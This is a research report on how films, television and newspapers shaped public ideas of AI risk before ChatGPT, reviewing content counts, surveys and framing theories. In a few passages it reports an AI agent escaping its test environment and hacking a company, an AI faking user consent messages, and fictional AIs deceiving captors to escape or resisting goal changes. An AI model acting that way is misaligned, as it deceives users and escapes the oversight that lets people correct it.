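# How entertainment media shaped public intuitions about AI risk before chatbots

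## The question, the media and the three frames

Before OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, most people had never used a program they would have called intelligent. What they believed about artificial intelligence (AI), and about what might go wrong with it, came largely from secondhand sources, including a good deal from entertainment. AI had been a stock subject of films, television and popular science for decades. A common claim is that films such as *The Terminator* (1984) did lasting harm by teaching the public to fear AI. In that film, a military computer network named Skynet starts a nuclear war and builds machines to hunt the survivors.

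Some writers bring up the films to calm fears about AI. In September 2026 a researcher resigned from the AI company Anthropic and wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The columnist Steven Greenhut replied in the R Street Institute's *Terminators aren’t coming for us yet, so chill over AI* (2026). He compared such warnings to scenes from the film and argued that regulation would mostly hinder useful products. Others use the films to explain why people want regulation. In the Technology Liberation Front's *Why the Endless Techno-Apocalyptica in Modern Sci-Fi?* (2022), Adam Thierer of the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre in the United States, argued that dystopian science fiction was shaping public and political ideas of AI, making heavy rules against hypothetical worst cases more likely.

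If the claim is true, part of the demand for regulation rests on stories, and governments have some reason to discount that part. If it is false, people with sound reasons for worry are being dismissed. The British media researcher Jenny Kitzinger called this kind of dismissal the "sci-fi alibi". According to *A sci-fi MI- és robotképeinek társadalmi hatása* (Pintér, 2026), a Hungarian review of the research, she argued that scientists blame fiction for public fears and so avoid a debate about the risks, although nobody knows quite how fiction affects opinion. *Envisioning AI futures* (Vicsek and Pinter, 2026) adds that people may dismiss a real danger because it resembles a film plot.

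### The period and the media

This report covers media from about 2010 to November 2022. These include films such as *Her* (2013), *Ex Machina* (2014) and *Avengers: Age of Ultron* (2015), series such as *Black Mirror* and *Westworld*, and the podcasts, explainer videos, talk shows and popular-science books in which scientists and entrepreneurs discussed superintelligence or the end of work. The report also includes older films, since people kept watching them and studios kept making sequels.

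Newspaper editors borrowed freely from entertainment, so readers could pick up the image of the Terminator without seeing the films. Emilia Javorsky works at the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI and other technologies. In Scientific American's *How New Science Fiction Could Help Us Improve AI*, she recalled that in the early days "every article that came out about our work had a Terminator in it".

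The period ends with ChatGPT because it gave people something other than stories to base their views on. Vicsek and Pinter traced this change in interviews with Hungarian students.

### Three frames, and one concern that needs no robot

A frame is a way of presenting an issue that picks out a problem, a cause and a remedy. Three frames recur in stories about the dangers of AI.

In the killer-robot frame, the danger is armed or hostile machines that attack people and sometimes take over. Skynet is the standard example, and the implied remedy is to destroy such machines or never build them. In the trolley-problem frame, the danger is a machine, usually a driverless car, that must choose who is harmed. The name comes from a philosophers' puzzle about a runaway tram that will kill five people unless someone diverts it towards one. In the usual version for cars, the brakes fail and the car must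 either run over pedestrians or swerve into a wall and kill its passenger. The remedy seems to be a better rule for choosing. In the job-loss frame, the danger is that machines replace human workers on a large scale, as in a headline that Thierer quotes, "Robots May Shatter the Global Economic Order Within a Decade". The remedies are economic, such as retraining or income support.

People bring up some of this without prompting. In *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*, Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues (2022) asked 1,936 American adults in March 2020 for the first thing that came to mind when they thought of AI. Fifty-six mentioned a takeover or the end of the world, 38 mentioned lost jobs, and 35 named *The Terminator* or Skynet. Self-driving vehicles came up 22 times, but none of the common categories of answer concerned a car choosing whom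 to hit. These numbers are small, and far more people (554) simply mentioned robots.

Researchers often sort coverage more coarsely than this. They use the label "social progress" for coverage that presents a technology as improving life, and "Pandora's box" for coverage that presents it as releasing dangers nobody can contain. Brewer and colleagues put job losses, invasion of privacy and threats to human existence under Pandora's box, so a study that reports only the total for that frame cannot show whether its audience had job losses or threats to human existence in mind.

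Loss of control is the concern that people could no longer direct or stop powerful AI systems. Films usually show it together with killer robots, but it is a separate concern that requires neither a robot nor ill will. Javorsky herself said that actual AI systems "have no malevolence". In July 2026 an OpenAI agent, a program that carries out tasks on its own, got out of its test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Kellman and Bahr (2026), in *For some, so-called 'Skynet Day' came too close to sci-fi*, reported that people immediately compared the incident to the film, although no machine had fired on anyone. Greenhut's column, though reassuring, cites a British group's count of 1,664 loss-of-control incidents in 2026. In one of them, an AI system inserted fake messages from its user to simulate consent.

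The killer-robot frame also covers machines that stay under human control, such as a drone that kills on a commander's order. So a person who finds *The Terminator* ridiculous has not taken any position on loss of control, and a poll about robot uprisings is weak evidence of what people think about that risk.

### How a story could change a belief

Researchers have proposed several ways in which media might act on beliefs. Four of them matter for AI.

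Brewer and colleagues use the communication scholar Robert Entman's definition of framing, which is selecting some aspects of an issue and making them more salient in a way that promotes a particular view of the problem and its treatment. The audience may then adopt the frame and use it when asked for an opinion. For example, a documentary about driverless lorries might follow a driver who has lost his job, and a viewer may come away thinking of AI as a labour problem. If the film instead followed the families of people killed by tired drivers, the same viewer might think of AI as a safety measure. A frame also differs from a positive or negative tone, because the same frame can support either. Brewer and colleagues give the example of the public accountability frame, which newspapers used in 2020 to justify both funding AI research for national security and banning government use of facial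 recognition.

Cultivation is the theory that repeated exposure to similar stories slowly shapes beliefs about the real world. A person who has watched machines turn on their makers in dozens of films and episodes over ten years may come to think a machine revolt is fairly likely, even though no single story persuaded him. Researchers disagree about which viewing matters. Some measure all television viewing, while others expect stronger effects from one genre, such as science fiction.

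Priming means bringing an idea to mind just before a question, which may change the answer. If an interviewer mentions *The Terminator* and then asks about military drones, some people may sound more hostile to drones than they otherwise would. Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter tested for this in an American survey experiment on autonomous weapons.

Narrative transportation is absorption in a story, which leaves people little attention for objections. In *Ex Machina*, a young programmer befriends a humanoid machine, which deceives him to escape. An absorbed viewer could come away believing, without having heard any argument, that a clever machine would lie to get free. Brewer and colleagues name transportation and on-screen realism as possible reasons why science fiction might affect attitudes, but they measured only how often people watched.

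Priming takes a minute and may wear off almost as fast, while cultivation is supposed to take years. A half-hour laboratory experiment can detect priming but is nearly useless for studying slower effects, so its results can neither establish nor refute cultivation.

### Four links

The claim that entertainment shaped later reactions to AI is really a chain of claims, and each of them has to hold:

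1. The content existed: films, programmes and articles did present AI in the way alleged.
2. People saw it, or met it at second hand.
3. It changed what they believed.
4. Those beliefs changed how the public or governments later reacted.

Researchers test whether the content existed by using content analysis, in which human coders or software count features of media texts by fixed rules. Box-office figures, ratings and survey questions about viewing show whether people saw the content, but they miss anyone who knows the Terminator only from jokes and news illustrations.

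It is hard to show that what people see in the media changes what they believe, and writers often skip this step. *Science fiction fears?* (Hughes and Kitzinger, 2008) describes an example from research on cloning. A 1999 article set out to show how dystopian stories, films and images influence public attitudes, but it relied on evidence about the content and included no research with members of the public.

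A survey can compare what people watch with what they believe, but if science fiction viewers are more afraid of AI, the reason may be that fearful people like frightening films. A panel survey, which questions the same people more than once, helps somewhat because it measures change. Brewer and colleagues questioned 1,205 of their respondents again about six months after the first interview. Experiments are better at establishing cause and effect because the researcher randomly assigns what people see, but they need a proper comparison. Pintér describes one in which 128 engineering students watched science fiction films, read an article about humans and robots, and then answered questions. Nearly half thought a technological takeover was realistic, but nobody had recorded their views beforehand, so the result is little evidence of the films' effect. Interviews and focus groups show how people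 use a story when they reason aloud, which no questionnaire does well, but they cannot measure how common an effect is. Pintér concludes that there are few experiments and no studies that follow audiences over the long term.

The evidence for the last link is polls repeated over time and policy records such as speeches, hearings and laws, but other causes could explain the same changes. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, blames the heads of AI companies for frightening the public. *They must be doing it for ulterior reasons* (Hong, 2026) reports that he called them irresponsible for spreading "doomsday narratives". Such warnings and the real incidents of 2026 could explain a rise in public alarm that year without any influence from films. A senator's mention of Skynet in a hearing shows that the link is possible, but it doesn't show whether the senator would have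 voted differently without the film.

### Three views of what media do

Thierer argues that media create fear. The best argument for this is that science fiction described robots in great detail long before anyone could buy one, so audiences had no experience to check the stories against. That is plausible, and it would make AI an unusually good candidate for media influence. But his evidence is a list of dark films, some alarming headlines and the opinions of other critics, which bears on whether the content existed and hardly at all on what audiences did with it. He says that such fears had already inspired precautionary rules in the European Union, but he does not show that any legislator got them from fiction. In 2022, Thierer could also treat the fear of runaway AI as baseless by quoting experts who said so, which is much harder to do after the Hugging Face break-in.

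Another view is that media express fears people already have. Pintér points out that the basic plots are far older than cinema. The story of Pandora's box is about a danger that nobody can put back, and the myth of Prometheus, whom the gods punished for giving people fire, is about who should control a technology. He also links the rise of dystopian fiction to the world wars, the dictatorships and the threat of nuclear destruction, which made hopeful futures hard to take seriously. If this is right, *The Terminator* sold tickets because people were already uneasy, and they would have been about as nervous without the film. But an ancient unease about artificial creatures cannot explain why an American in 2020 answers a question about AI with the word "Skynet", so films at least gave the fear a particular form. The columnist James Pethokoukis takes both positions in Faster, Please!'s *Future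 Schlock*, where he writes that Hollywood has "both reflected and encouraged" gloom about the future. He may well be right, but the phrase leaves open how much Hollywood did of each.

The remaining view is that audiences don't take fiction at face value but still use it to think about technology. Its main support comes from Hughes and Kitzinger, who ran 20 focus groups with 133 people in England and Wales. The groups discussed genetically modified (GM) crops, stem cell research and nanotechnology, not AI. Participants named more than 40 books and films, but most of them knew how such plots work. One said that a film in which all the clones were nice would fail at the box office. Some used fiction to make fun of a fear. One woman said the phrase "Franken foods" made her laugh, and joked about monster carrots chasing people down the street. When participants thought a grim story might come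 true, they supported their view with real events such as thalidomide or the atomic bomb. Only one of the 20 groups based its whole picture of human cloning on films.

Of these results, the comparison between technologies fits least well with the idea that fiction creates fear. Nanotechnology was the topic participants knew best from science fiction, but it worried them least. They could hardly think of a story about GM crops, which worried them most. The British press also referred to fiction more often in articles on nanotechnology (26%) than in those on GM crops (9%). However, the comparison covers only three technologies, and much of the nanotechnology fiction that participants remembered was about medical cures. Hughes and Kitzinger also warn against taking people at their word when they say that fiction does not affect them.

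Experts seem to do much the same thing. The political scientist Daniel Drezner argues in *Why Science Fiction Informs How People Think About Science Facts* that catastrophes caused by new technology are so rare that history offers few examples to reason from, so experts and ordinary citizens alike fall back on fictional ones. This reasoning can go wrong even when no one treats a film as a forecast. A person may think a robot war is very unlikely but be unable to picture any other AI disaster in detail. A survey that measures only her fear would miss this.

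## How films and television series portrayed AI

Critics of how film and television portrayed AI tend to say that nearly all of it was hostile. "The big problem with AI in fiction is dystopia," the anthropologist Beth Singler said in the University of Cambridge's *From Homer to HAL*. A writer in Scientific American complained that entertainment often ignores the technology's promise "in favor of portraying our worst fears". Several researchers have tested this impression by counting, but they got quite different results, mainly because they counted different things.

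### What the counts found

Christopher Noessel, a designer who then worked at IBM, scored films and television series from −2 (very negative about AI) to +2 (very positive) for *Untold AI* (2018), a series on his blog about science fiction interfaces. *The Terminator* got −2 because it has nothing to balance the evil machines. *Transformers*, in which good robots fight bad ones, got 0, and *Star Trek: The Next Generation* got +2 for its android officer, Data. The average rose slowly from the very negative *Metropolis* (1927) to slightly below zero by 2017. The scores are one man's judgement on a deliberately crude scale, but they suggest that portrayals of AI were not uniformly hostile.

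A neutral average may also describe very few actual films, since scores of −2 and +2 cancel out. *Robots in movies* (Oliveira and Yadollahi, 2024) analysed 34 popular films and franchises with social robots (robots that interact with people). The robots tended to be either extremely sociable or violent and destructive, and the sociable kind was slightly more common. Their relations with humans were mostly friendly or antagonistic.

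Nadine Hammele's book on Western feature films from the 1970s to the 2010s gives more room to threat. She defined AI narrowly, leaving out cyborgs and robots from alien planets. According to Kurpicz-Briki's summary in *Threat, liberation and relationship*, AI endangers the whole of society in 15 films and individuals in another 14. In 21 films the danger comes from people, and a good AI has to be freed from those who want to imprison, reprogramme or destroy it. The remaining 20 are about relationships: 13 romances, 4 friendships and 3 stories of parent and child. If no film appears twice, AI is the threat in 29 of 70 films, or 41%, which makes this the largest group.

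Peiro, Loup and Aroles (2025), in *The Fictional Archetypes of AI*, used software to sort the synopses of 113 films by their vocabulary. They named the largest class "antagonist" (27%) and the next largest "support" (22%). These percentages are shares of text, so longer synopses count for more, and 27% is not the proportion of films with a hostile AI. Words typical of the antagonist class include "door", "truck", "window" and "gun", so to some extent the software was detecting chases and shoot-outs, whether or not an AI was the attacker.

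The most favorable figure for screen robots comes from a group of robotics engineers in Tehran. In *Does cinema form the future of robotics?*, Saffari, Hosseini and colleagues (2021) examined 108 robots from 134 popular titles. Of the 59 that worked as servants or assistants, 49 stayed loyal to their owners. This is good evidence that robot servants seldom rebel on screen. It is weaker evidence about robots in general, because the group classed machines built to fight, such as the T-1000 in *Terminator 2*, separately, as soldiers.

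### Why the answers differ

Some of the disagreement comes from the choice of titles and characters. The 108 robots include F.R.I.D.A.Y., a helpful assistant in *Avengers: Age of Ultron*, but not Ultron, the film's villain. They also include Doctor Octopus from *Spider-Man 2*, a man with mechanical arms. Peiro and colleagues' 113 films include *The Imitation Game*, a drama about Alan Turing's wartime codebreaking. Hammele's rule against cyborgs would presumably exclude *RoboCop*, which Peiro and colleagues place in their antagonist class.

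Researchers also tend to overlook AI that works. In *What AI Stories Aren't We Telling (That We Should Be)?*, Noessel explains that his sample of roughly 115 titles leaves out "mundane" technology such as the doors in *Star Trek*. The doors seem to guess whether a person means to walk through them, but they carry almost no risk and no story depends on them. Leaving them out was sensible for his purposes, but a count restricted to AI that matters to the plot will include a lot of AI that causes trouble, because plots need conflict.

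Noessel's figures also depend on what he counted as one item. He gave five *Terminator* films and eight *Black Mirror* episodes an entry each, but all five seasons of *Person of Interest* share a single entry. In *Untold AI* he concedes that *Star Trek: The Next Generation* counts no more than *Age of Ultron*, although audiences have probably spent far more time watching Data, who wants to be human, than Ultron, who wants to destroy humanity.

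Giving popular titles more weight could make the overall portrayal of AI look either darker or brighter. *The Terminator* is famous, but Peiro and colleagues' "support" class consists mainly of *Star Wars* films, which have big budgets, high takings and helpful robots. None of these studies weighted its results by audience size. Ticket sales also would not show which machines people remember, and a few vivid villains could matter more than many friendly droids.

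How a researcher categorizes hostility also affects how common it appears. Noessel tagged each title with the messages a viewer might take from it, a process he calls "much more of a craft than a science", and ranked the 35 messages by frequency. "AI will be useful servants" came first and "AI will be evil" only seventh. But he listed "AI will seek to subjugate us" (third), "AI will seek to eliminate humans" (fourteenth) and "AI will violently defend itself" (sixteenth) separately. Had he merged these with "AI will be evil", the combined message might well have come first.

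The counts fit the claim that AI on screen was seldom ordinary, but none of them establishes the stronger claim that most titles presented it as hostile. Kurpicz-Briki mentions another study, by P. Murphy, which found that films usually portray AI negatively or ambivalently and rarely neutrally.

Researchers agree more about how the stories changed. Noessel found a sharp increase in AI titles after 2010, and about a third of the titles in Saffari and colleagues' sample date from its last five years. Both samples probably exaggerate the increase, because people remember recent titles more easily and Saffari and colleagues chose films for their current popularity. In the films Hammele studied, dangerous machines from the 1970s to the 1990s were strong or hard to destroy, while those of the 2010s relied more on cunning, manipulation and networks. Noessel also found that deception had become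 one of the most popular themes of recent years.

### Four hopes and four fears

Hostility is only one thing that can go wrong in these stories. In *Hopes and fears for intelligent machines in fiction and reality*, Cave and Dihal (2019) surveyed 300 works of fiction and non-fiction and grouped their findings into four pairs, each consisting of a hope and the fear that comes with it.

| Hope | Paired fear |
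|---|---|
| Immortality: much longer lives | Inhumanity: losing one's identity |
| Ease: a life free of work | Obsolescence: becoming redundant |
| Gratification: AI fulfils one's desires | Alienation: people become redundant to each other |
| Dominance: AI gives power over others | Uprising: AI turns against us |

On this account, control determines whether a story expresses a hope or a fear. An army of robots is a hope for the general who commands it and a fear once it stops obeying him. The scheme lists the fears but does not measure how common each one is. The killer-robot frame overlaps with uprising, and the job-loss frame with obsolescence. The trolley-problem frame has no obvious place, because a car that must choose whom to hit has not rebelled and nobody has become redundant.

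The Royal Society's *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter* draws on four workshops with more than 150 experts in 2017 and 2018. It came from a project on AI stories involving Britain's national academy of sciences and the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge, where Cave and Dihal worked. The report describes popular portrayals in the English-speaking West as either exaggeratedly optimistic or "melodramatically pessimistic". This is mostly expert opinion, though it fits Oliveira and Yadollahi's count, which also found polarised portrayals of robots. Workshop participants also heard about an analysis of a large collection of film subtitles, in which control, or the loss of it, was a recurring theme of films about AI.

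The experts also noticed that fictional AI often has a human body, and they offered three explanations: people treat themselves as the model of intelligence, they imagine machines doing human jobs, and film and television need bodies to show. Two counts support their observation. Seventy-four of Saffari and colleagues' 108 robots were humanoid, and Noessel found robots of some kind in about 84% of his titles (74% according to a later post in his series). The Royal Society's examples of AI without a body, such as the governing Minds of Iain M. Banks's *Culture* novels, all come from books.

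Giving an AI a body affects which danger an audience notices. When a robot with a steel skeleton fires a gun, the gun is the obvious danger, and the software behind the decision to fire is much harder to film.

### Five works, five dangers

*Avengers: Age of Ultron* (2015) is the closest of these five to the killer-robot frame. The inventor Tony Stark wants a system that will protect the Earth so that his team of superheroes can retire. He and a colleague secretly try to build one using an alien intelligence they barely understand. The result, Ultron, decides that human beings are the obstacle to peace, builds an army of robot bodies, and lifts a city into the sky to drop it. The disaster comes from a vague goal and a hasty inventor, but Ultron is also sarcastic and resentful of Stark, so a viewer could easily take it for an ordinary villain. The film doesn't reject AI entirely, since another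 artificial being, Vision, helps to defeat Ultron. It was one of the biggest box-office successes of its year, and far more people saw it in cinemas than saw *Ex Machina* or *Her*.

In *Ex Machina* (2014), the danger is a machine that can persuade someone to free it. Nathan, the head of an internet company, invites a young employee, Caleb, to judge whether a humanoid robot called Ava has a mind. Nathan's real test is whether Ava can use Caleb to escape. Caleb secretly changes the locks' programming for her, and Ava kills Nathan with another robot's help and escapes, leaving Caleb shut inside. Noessel treats the film as an illustration of the "AI box problem", which asks whether anyone can safely confine a clever system that can talk to its guards.

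Nathan has imprisoned Ava and scrapped the robots he built before her, so the plot can also be read as a prisoner's escape. A researcher using Hammele's categories could reasonably file it under either threats to individuals or liberation. *Westworld* (2016–2022), a series about a theme park whose robot hosts rise up against the people who abuse them, is similarly ambiguous. The Royal Society's report groups it with the *Terminator* films as a tale of rebellion, but also says that viewers identify easily with the hosts because human actors play them.

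*Person of Interest* (2011–2016) portrays AI risk without robots. A programmer, Harold Finch, has built the Machine, a surveillance system that predicts terrorist attacks for the American government. It also predicts ordinary murders, which the government ignores, so Finch's small team uses a back door to prevent them. Finch distrusts the Machine and has limited what it can tell people and what it can do. In later seasons the team faces Samaritan, a rival system with no such limits, which gains access to the government's surveillance and uses it to manipulate people and kill those who threaten it. The two systems have similar abilities but differ in how their makers built and restricted them, which is much closer to loss of control as researchers discuss it than anything in *The Terminator*.

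In *Untold AI video*, Noessel (2020) ranks *Person of Interest* first among the films and series he assessed for keeping to the science. He gave each title one point for every message that matched a concern of AI experts, subtracted five for every myth, and multiplied the total by the title's score on the review site Rotten Tomatoes. The ranking therefore rewards good reviews as well as accuracy, which may help explain why *Alien* came second.

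In *Her* (2013), Theodore, a lonely man who writes other people's letters for a living, falls in love with Samantha, the voice of his new operating system. Samantha develops faster than he does. She turns out to be talking with thousands of other people and to be in love with hundreds of them, and in the end she and the other systems leave. Nobody attacks anyone in the film, but Samantha gives Theodore what he wanted so well that he is bereft when she goes. In Cave and Dihal's terms, this is gratification turning into alienation. Saffari and colleagues classify Samantha as a "servant". Noessel suggests that a better-informed audience might take the film as an "important, dire warning", though many viewers understandably took it for a sad romance.

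*Black Mirror*, an anthology series that began in 2011, portrays AI in very different ways. In "Be Right Back" (2013), a bereaved woman orders a replica of her partner, based on his messages and online posts. It behaves much as he did, but she can neither accept it nor get rid of it. In "Hated in the Nation" (2016), robotic bees pollinate plants in place of real ones. A hacker uses them to kill people, and the public chooses the first victims by condemning them online. In "Metalhead" (2017), a killer robotic dog hunts a woman across a wasteland, and nobody explains who built it or why. "San Junipero" (2016) is almost cheerful, with two women finding love in a simulated town where the dead can go on living. Survey data on whether people watch *Black Mirror* therefore don't show which of these ideas they have met.

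### Dangers that were rarely shown

Noessel mainly wanted to know which stories about AI nobody was telling. He collected recommendations from several groups of AI experts, reduced them to a list and checked which ones matched a message in the films and series he studied. In *Untold AI* he reports that 22 of the recommendations appeared on screen and 27 did not. Those that appeared include keeping AI controllable, making its goals match human ones, banning autonomous weapons and protecting privacy.

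Screen fiction often showed loss of control but seldom showed how it might happen. The match between a film and a concern could be very loose. A film in which machines try to enslave humanity counted towards the concern about goals even if it didn't suggest how the machines came to have that goal. Noessel complains that AI villains are often wrong "for no reason or a silly reason", such as a wish for revenge. The messages that come closest to explaining how an AI might go wrong were among the rarer ones. "An unreasonable optimizer", meaning a system that pursues its goal by means most people would reject, came 23rd out of 35. The idea that an AI will resist changes to a damaging goal came 25th, and the idea that it will interpret instructions in surprising ways came 26th. The spontaneous awakening of feelings or consciousness, which he regards as a myth, came tenth.

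Mass unemployment is also on the list of missing concerns. Its absence is surprising because people often name it as a danger of AI, and it suggests that screen fiction did less to shape the job-loss frame than the killer-robot frame. The series *Humans* (2015–2018), which Noessel did not include, partly addresses the concern. It is set in a Britain where humanoid robots have taken over much of the housework and low-paid labour, and some characters wonder what is left for them to do, but most of the plot is about a few robots that have become conscious. The trolley-problem frame is even harder to find, and none of Noessel's 35 messages fits it.

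Noessel also found no stories about more bureaucratic concerns, such as whether an AI can explain its decisions, whether a person can appeal to a human reviewer, or who is liable when a system causes damage. He found none about unreliable AI either, since the machines in his sample nearly always work as designed. He attributes these gaps to the fact that building and testing software is slow and repetitive, and that a story about monitoring an AI must explain both the AI and the monitor before anything can happen. But he admits he has no idea why there was so little about monitoring, when television has made courtrooms and police work exciting for decades.

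It is unclear whether films and television had covered biased AI. Noessel counted freedom from bias among the concerns that had appeared on screen. The novelist Martha Wells, in *Artificial Intelligence in Fiction, Fact, and Our Dreams for the Future* (2020), thought that fiction had covered only a small percentage of what could go wrong. Her example was an AI that picks up racism and misogyny from the internet users it is supposed to moderate. The only programme she could think of that came close was the office comedy *Better Off Ted*, in which a company installs an AI to run its lifts. Its makers have trained it to recognise only the white employees, so nobody else can get around the building.

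## How newspapers and popular science covered AI

Newspapers keep searchable archives, so researchers have counted far more articles about AI than films. Most of the coverage they found was favourable, and much of it was business news. Rasmus Nielsen, then director of the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism in Oxford, reports in *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* that several computer scientists complain in private about relentlessly negative articles obsessed with "killer robots". He grants that such articles exist but thinks the research mostly contradicts the complaint.

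### Thirty years of *The New York Times*

*Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Fast and Horvitz, 2017) is one of the longest counts of AI coverage. It draws on every article *The New York Times* published between January 1986 and May 2016, more than 3 million in all. Software picked out the paragraphs containing "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot", which left a little over 8,000. Fast and Horvitz used paragraphs because whole articles took people too long to label and single sentences often made no sense out of context.

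Fast and Horvitz hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, to label the paragraphs. Three workers read each paragraph, for 15 cents each. They rated how closely it concerned AI and how pessimistic or optimistic it was about AI's future, and marked which hopes and concerns from a list appeared in it. The concerns included loss of control, military uses and harm to employment. Fast and Horvitz dropped the paragraphs that had little to do with AI, grouped the rest by article and averaged the ratings. They counted articles above the midpoint of the scale as optimistic and those below it as pessimistic.

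They used a looser rule for the hopes and concerns. They labelled a paragraph if at least one worker ticked it, and counted an article if it had at least one labelled paragraph. To check the error rate, they reread every paragraph ticked for military uses and found that 81% were labelled correctly. Requiring two votes removed the errors but lost 41% of the genuine cases, and requiring three lost 82%. Since many of the concerns were rare, they accepted some false positives.

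This check covered only military uses, which are fairly easy to recognise. Loss of control is vaguer, and workers may well have made more mistakes with it. Its definition gives "Skynet or 'Ex Machina' scenarios" as examples, so a worker could reasonably have ticked the box for a paragraph that only described the plot of a film.

Articles about AI became less common after 1987, when the field entered an "AI winter" of disappointed expectations. The number of articles was lowest in 1995 and rose steeply from late 2009. Optimistic articles were two to three times as common as pessimistic ones over the whole period, but the share of AI articles that expressed a fear of losing control more than tripled between the 1980s and the last years of the study.

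That tripling rests on very little material. Fast and Horvitz found only 231 mentions of loss of control in thirty years, fewer than eight a year on average, so the figure for the 1980s must come from a handful of articles. The exact multiple means little, but the increase is more believable. Fast and Horvitz also trained a program on the labelled paragraphs and ran it on Reddit posts about AI from 2010 to 2015, where this fear followed a similar trend. The program's precision was about 0.8 in a sample of 100 posts that they checked.

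### How optimism and fear could grow together

The two results are compatible because Fast and Horvitz averaged an article's tone over its paragraphs about AI but recorded a fear if even one paragraph expressed it. If an article described a program that diagnoses eye disease and, near the end, quoted a physicist who worries that people will lose control of AI, it would probably count as optimistic and would also count as voicing that fear.

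The growth in coverage also matters, because readers can see more mentions of loss of control even when the overall tone stays the same. For example, a hypothetical newspaper might run 100 articles on AI in one year and 1,000 in a later year. In both years 60% are optimistic and 25% pessimistic, but the share that mentions loss of control rises from 2% to 7%. Someone who read every article would have come across the idea in two articles in the first year and 70 in the later one.

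The reasons for journalists' pessimism also changed. In 1988 the common complaint was that AI had failed to deliver, but this faded over the following decades. By 2015 some articles were about the dangers of AI succeeding. A steady ratio of optimists to pessimists can hide this sort of change.

The articles that Fast and Horvitz quote give little sign that films caused the increase. One, from 2009, is about computer scientists debating whether to limit research that might lead to a loss of human control. Horvitz had co-chaired a panel on the subject that year, and a front-page story about its meeting appeared shortly before coverage rose sharply. Another, from 2015, explains why Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking were worried. The evidence on science fiction is mixed. The newspaper's own subject keywords linked "science fiction" to AI most strongly in the early 1990s, well before the fear became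 common. But the share of AI articles that discussed AI in fiction also grew over the thirty years.

### Counts from other newspapers

For *Framing Artificial Intelligence in American Newspapers*, Chuan, Tsai and Cho (2019) had three graduate students code 399 articles published in five newspapers between January 2009 and September 2018. About 53% mentioned at least one benefit of AI, and about 48% mentioned at least one risk. Obozintsev (2018) coded 64 stories from three newspapers and CNN for *From Skynet to Siri*, her master's thesis at the University of Delaware. She found the social progress frame in 43 stories (67%) and the Pandora's box frame in 21 (33%).

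Part of the difference comes from what the researchers counted as negative. Chuan and colleagues counted ordinary shortcomings of the technology as risks, such as a program that doesn't work very well, which wouldn't fit the Pandora's box frame. Obozintsev's figure for that frame is also shaky. A second person coded a fifth of her stories, and she says their agreement on the frame may have been largely chance.

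These studies are also not really separate tests of what Fast and Horvitz found. *The New York Times* supplied 37 of Obozintsev's 64 stories and well over half of the articles from which Chuan and colleagues drew their sample. Much of what researchers know about American coverage of AI before ChatGPT therefore comes from one newspaper.

The most common risks in Chuan and colleagues' sample were shortcomings of the technology, loss of jobs and loss of privacy. Newspapers therefore covered job loss regularly, while screen fiction, on Noessel's evidence, did not. Threat was the main topic of 34 articles (9%) and science fiction of 15 (4%). The coders also rated how specifically each article described a risk or benefit. They found the discussion of job losses, privacy and misuse fairly concrete, more so than the discussion of benefits, but the discussion of threats to human existence and "runaway"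 technology was much vaguer. A reader could have learned that clever people feared AI without learning how the disaster was supposed to happen. Noessel made much the same complaint about films.

Nguyen and Hekman (2022), in *The news framing of artificial intelligence*, looked beyond American newspapers. They collected 3,098 articles from *The New York Times*, *The Guardian* and the technology publications *Wired* and *Gizmodo*, dated January 2010 to May 2021, and had software sort them by vocabulary into 14 groups. Three of the groups come close to the frames familiar from entertainment:

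| Group of articles | Number | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| AI weapons | 110 | 3.6% |
| Automation of labour | 93 | 3.0% |
| Autonomous vehicles and robots | 77 | 2.5% |
| Robots in culture | 691 | 22.3% |
| AI and research | 564 | 18.2% |

The first three groups make up only 9% of the articles. This understates how often the dangers came up, because the software put each article in only one group, and a business story that mentions redundancies would probably be grouped with business. The figure for vehicles overstates how often the trolley-problem frame appeared, because it includes every article about driverless cars, whether or not the car has to choose whom to hit.

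"Robots in culture" is the largest group. Its typical words include "fiction", "book", "novel" and "series", so many of these articles probably discussed stories about AI. The group also covers art and general commentary, and Nguyen and Hekman do not say how much of it concerned science fiction. Still, its size suggests that reviews were one way film plots reached people secondhand.

### More critical, but about what?

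Coverage became more critical over time in both of the larger recent counts. In Chuan and colleagues' sample, negative articles became more common as coverage grew, especially in 2018, and the share of articles that touched on ethics rose from 8% in 2017 to 27% in 2018. In Nguyen and Hekman's sample, the number of articles on government and regulation rose from 2 in 2012 to 84 in 2019.

The risks that Nguyen and Hekman searched for were biased data, surveillance, cybercrime and cyberwar, and disinformation. More than half of the articles mentioned at least one of them, most often bias. Their list did not include job losses or loss of control, so they could not have detected an increase in either. Their findings show that the press was paying more attention to what companies and governments were already doing with AI, but they aren't evidence of a growing fear of dangerous machines.

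Software may also misjudge an article's tone. Zai, Rohrbach and Hänggli Fricker (2025), in *Voices and media frames in the public debate on artificial intelligence*, had people and software analyse the same Swiss, German, British and American newspaper articles. On whether AI brings progress, the people found mostly favourable positions and the software mostly unfavourable ones. The researchers attribute this difference to the software's weak grasp of context. An article about a program that detects cancer, for instance, is good news but full of unpleasant words. Nguyen and Hekman used a different method, and a similar error in their results would distort the level of criticism more than the trend, unless the subjects of the articles also changed. They did change, so there is some doubt about how much of the trend reflects a change in criticism.

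Longer articles may also explain a little of the increase in recorded fears, though they could hardly account for a tripling. Nguyen and Hekman found that the average article on AI grew by about 39% between 2010 and 2020. If articles in *The New York Times* also grew longer during the years that Fast and Horvitz studied, each had more room for a worried paragraph, and one such paragraph was enough for the article to be counted.

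### Who supplied the stories

Much of the optimism probably came from companies. *An Industry-Led Debate* (Brennen, Howard and Nielsen, 2018) analysed eight months of reporting on AI in six mainstream British news outlets. Nearly 60% of the articles were about industry products, initiatives or announcements. A third of the sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities. It concluded that journalists often amplified companies' self-interested claims about what AI could do.

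An article that begins with a product launch will tend to present AI as a solution to a problem, whatever the journalist thinks of it. Critics, if they appear at all, are likely to come later in the article. American coverage looks similar in this respect. Business and the economy was the main topic of 143 of the 399 articles in Chuan and colleagues' study, and almost two-thirds of the articles cited someone from a company.

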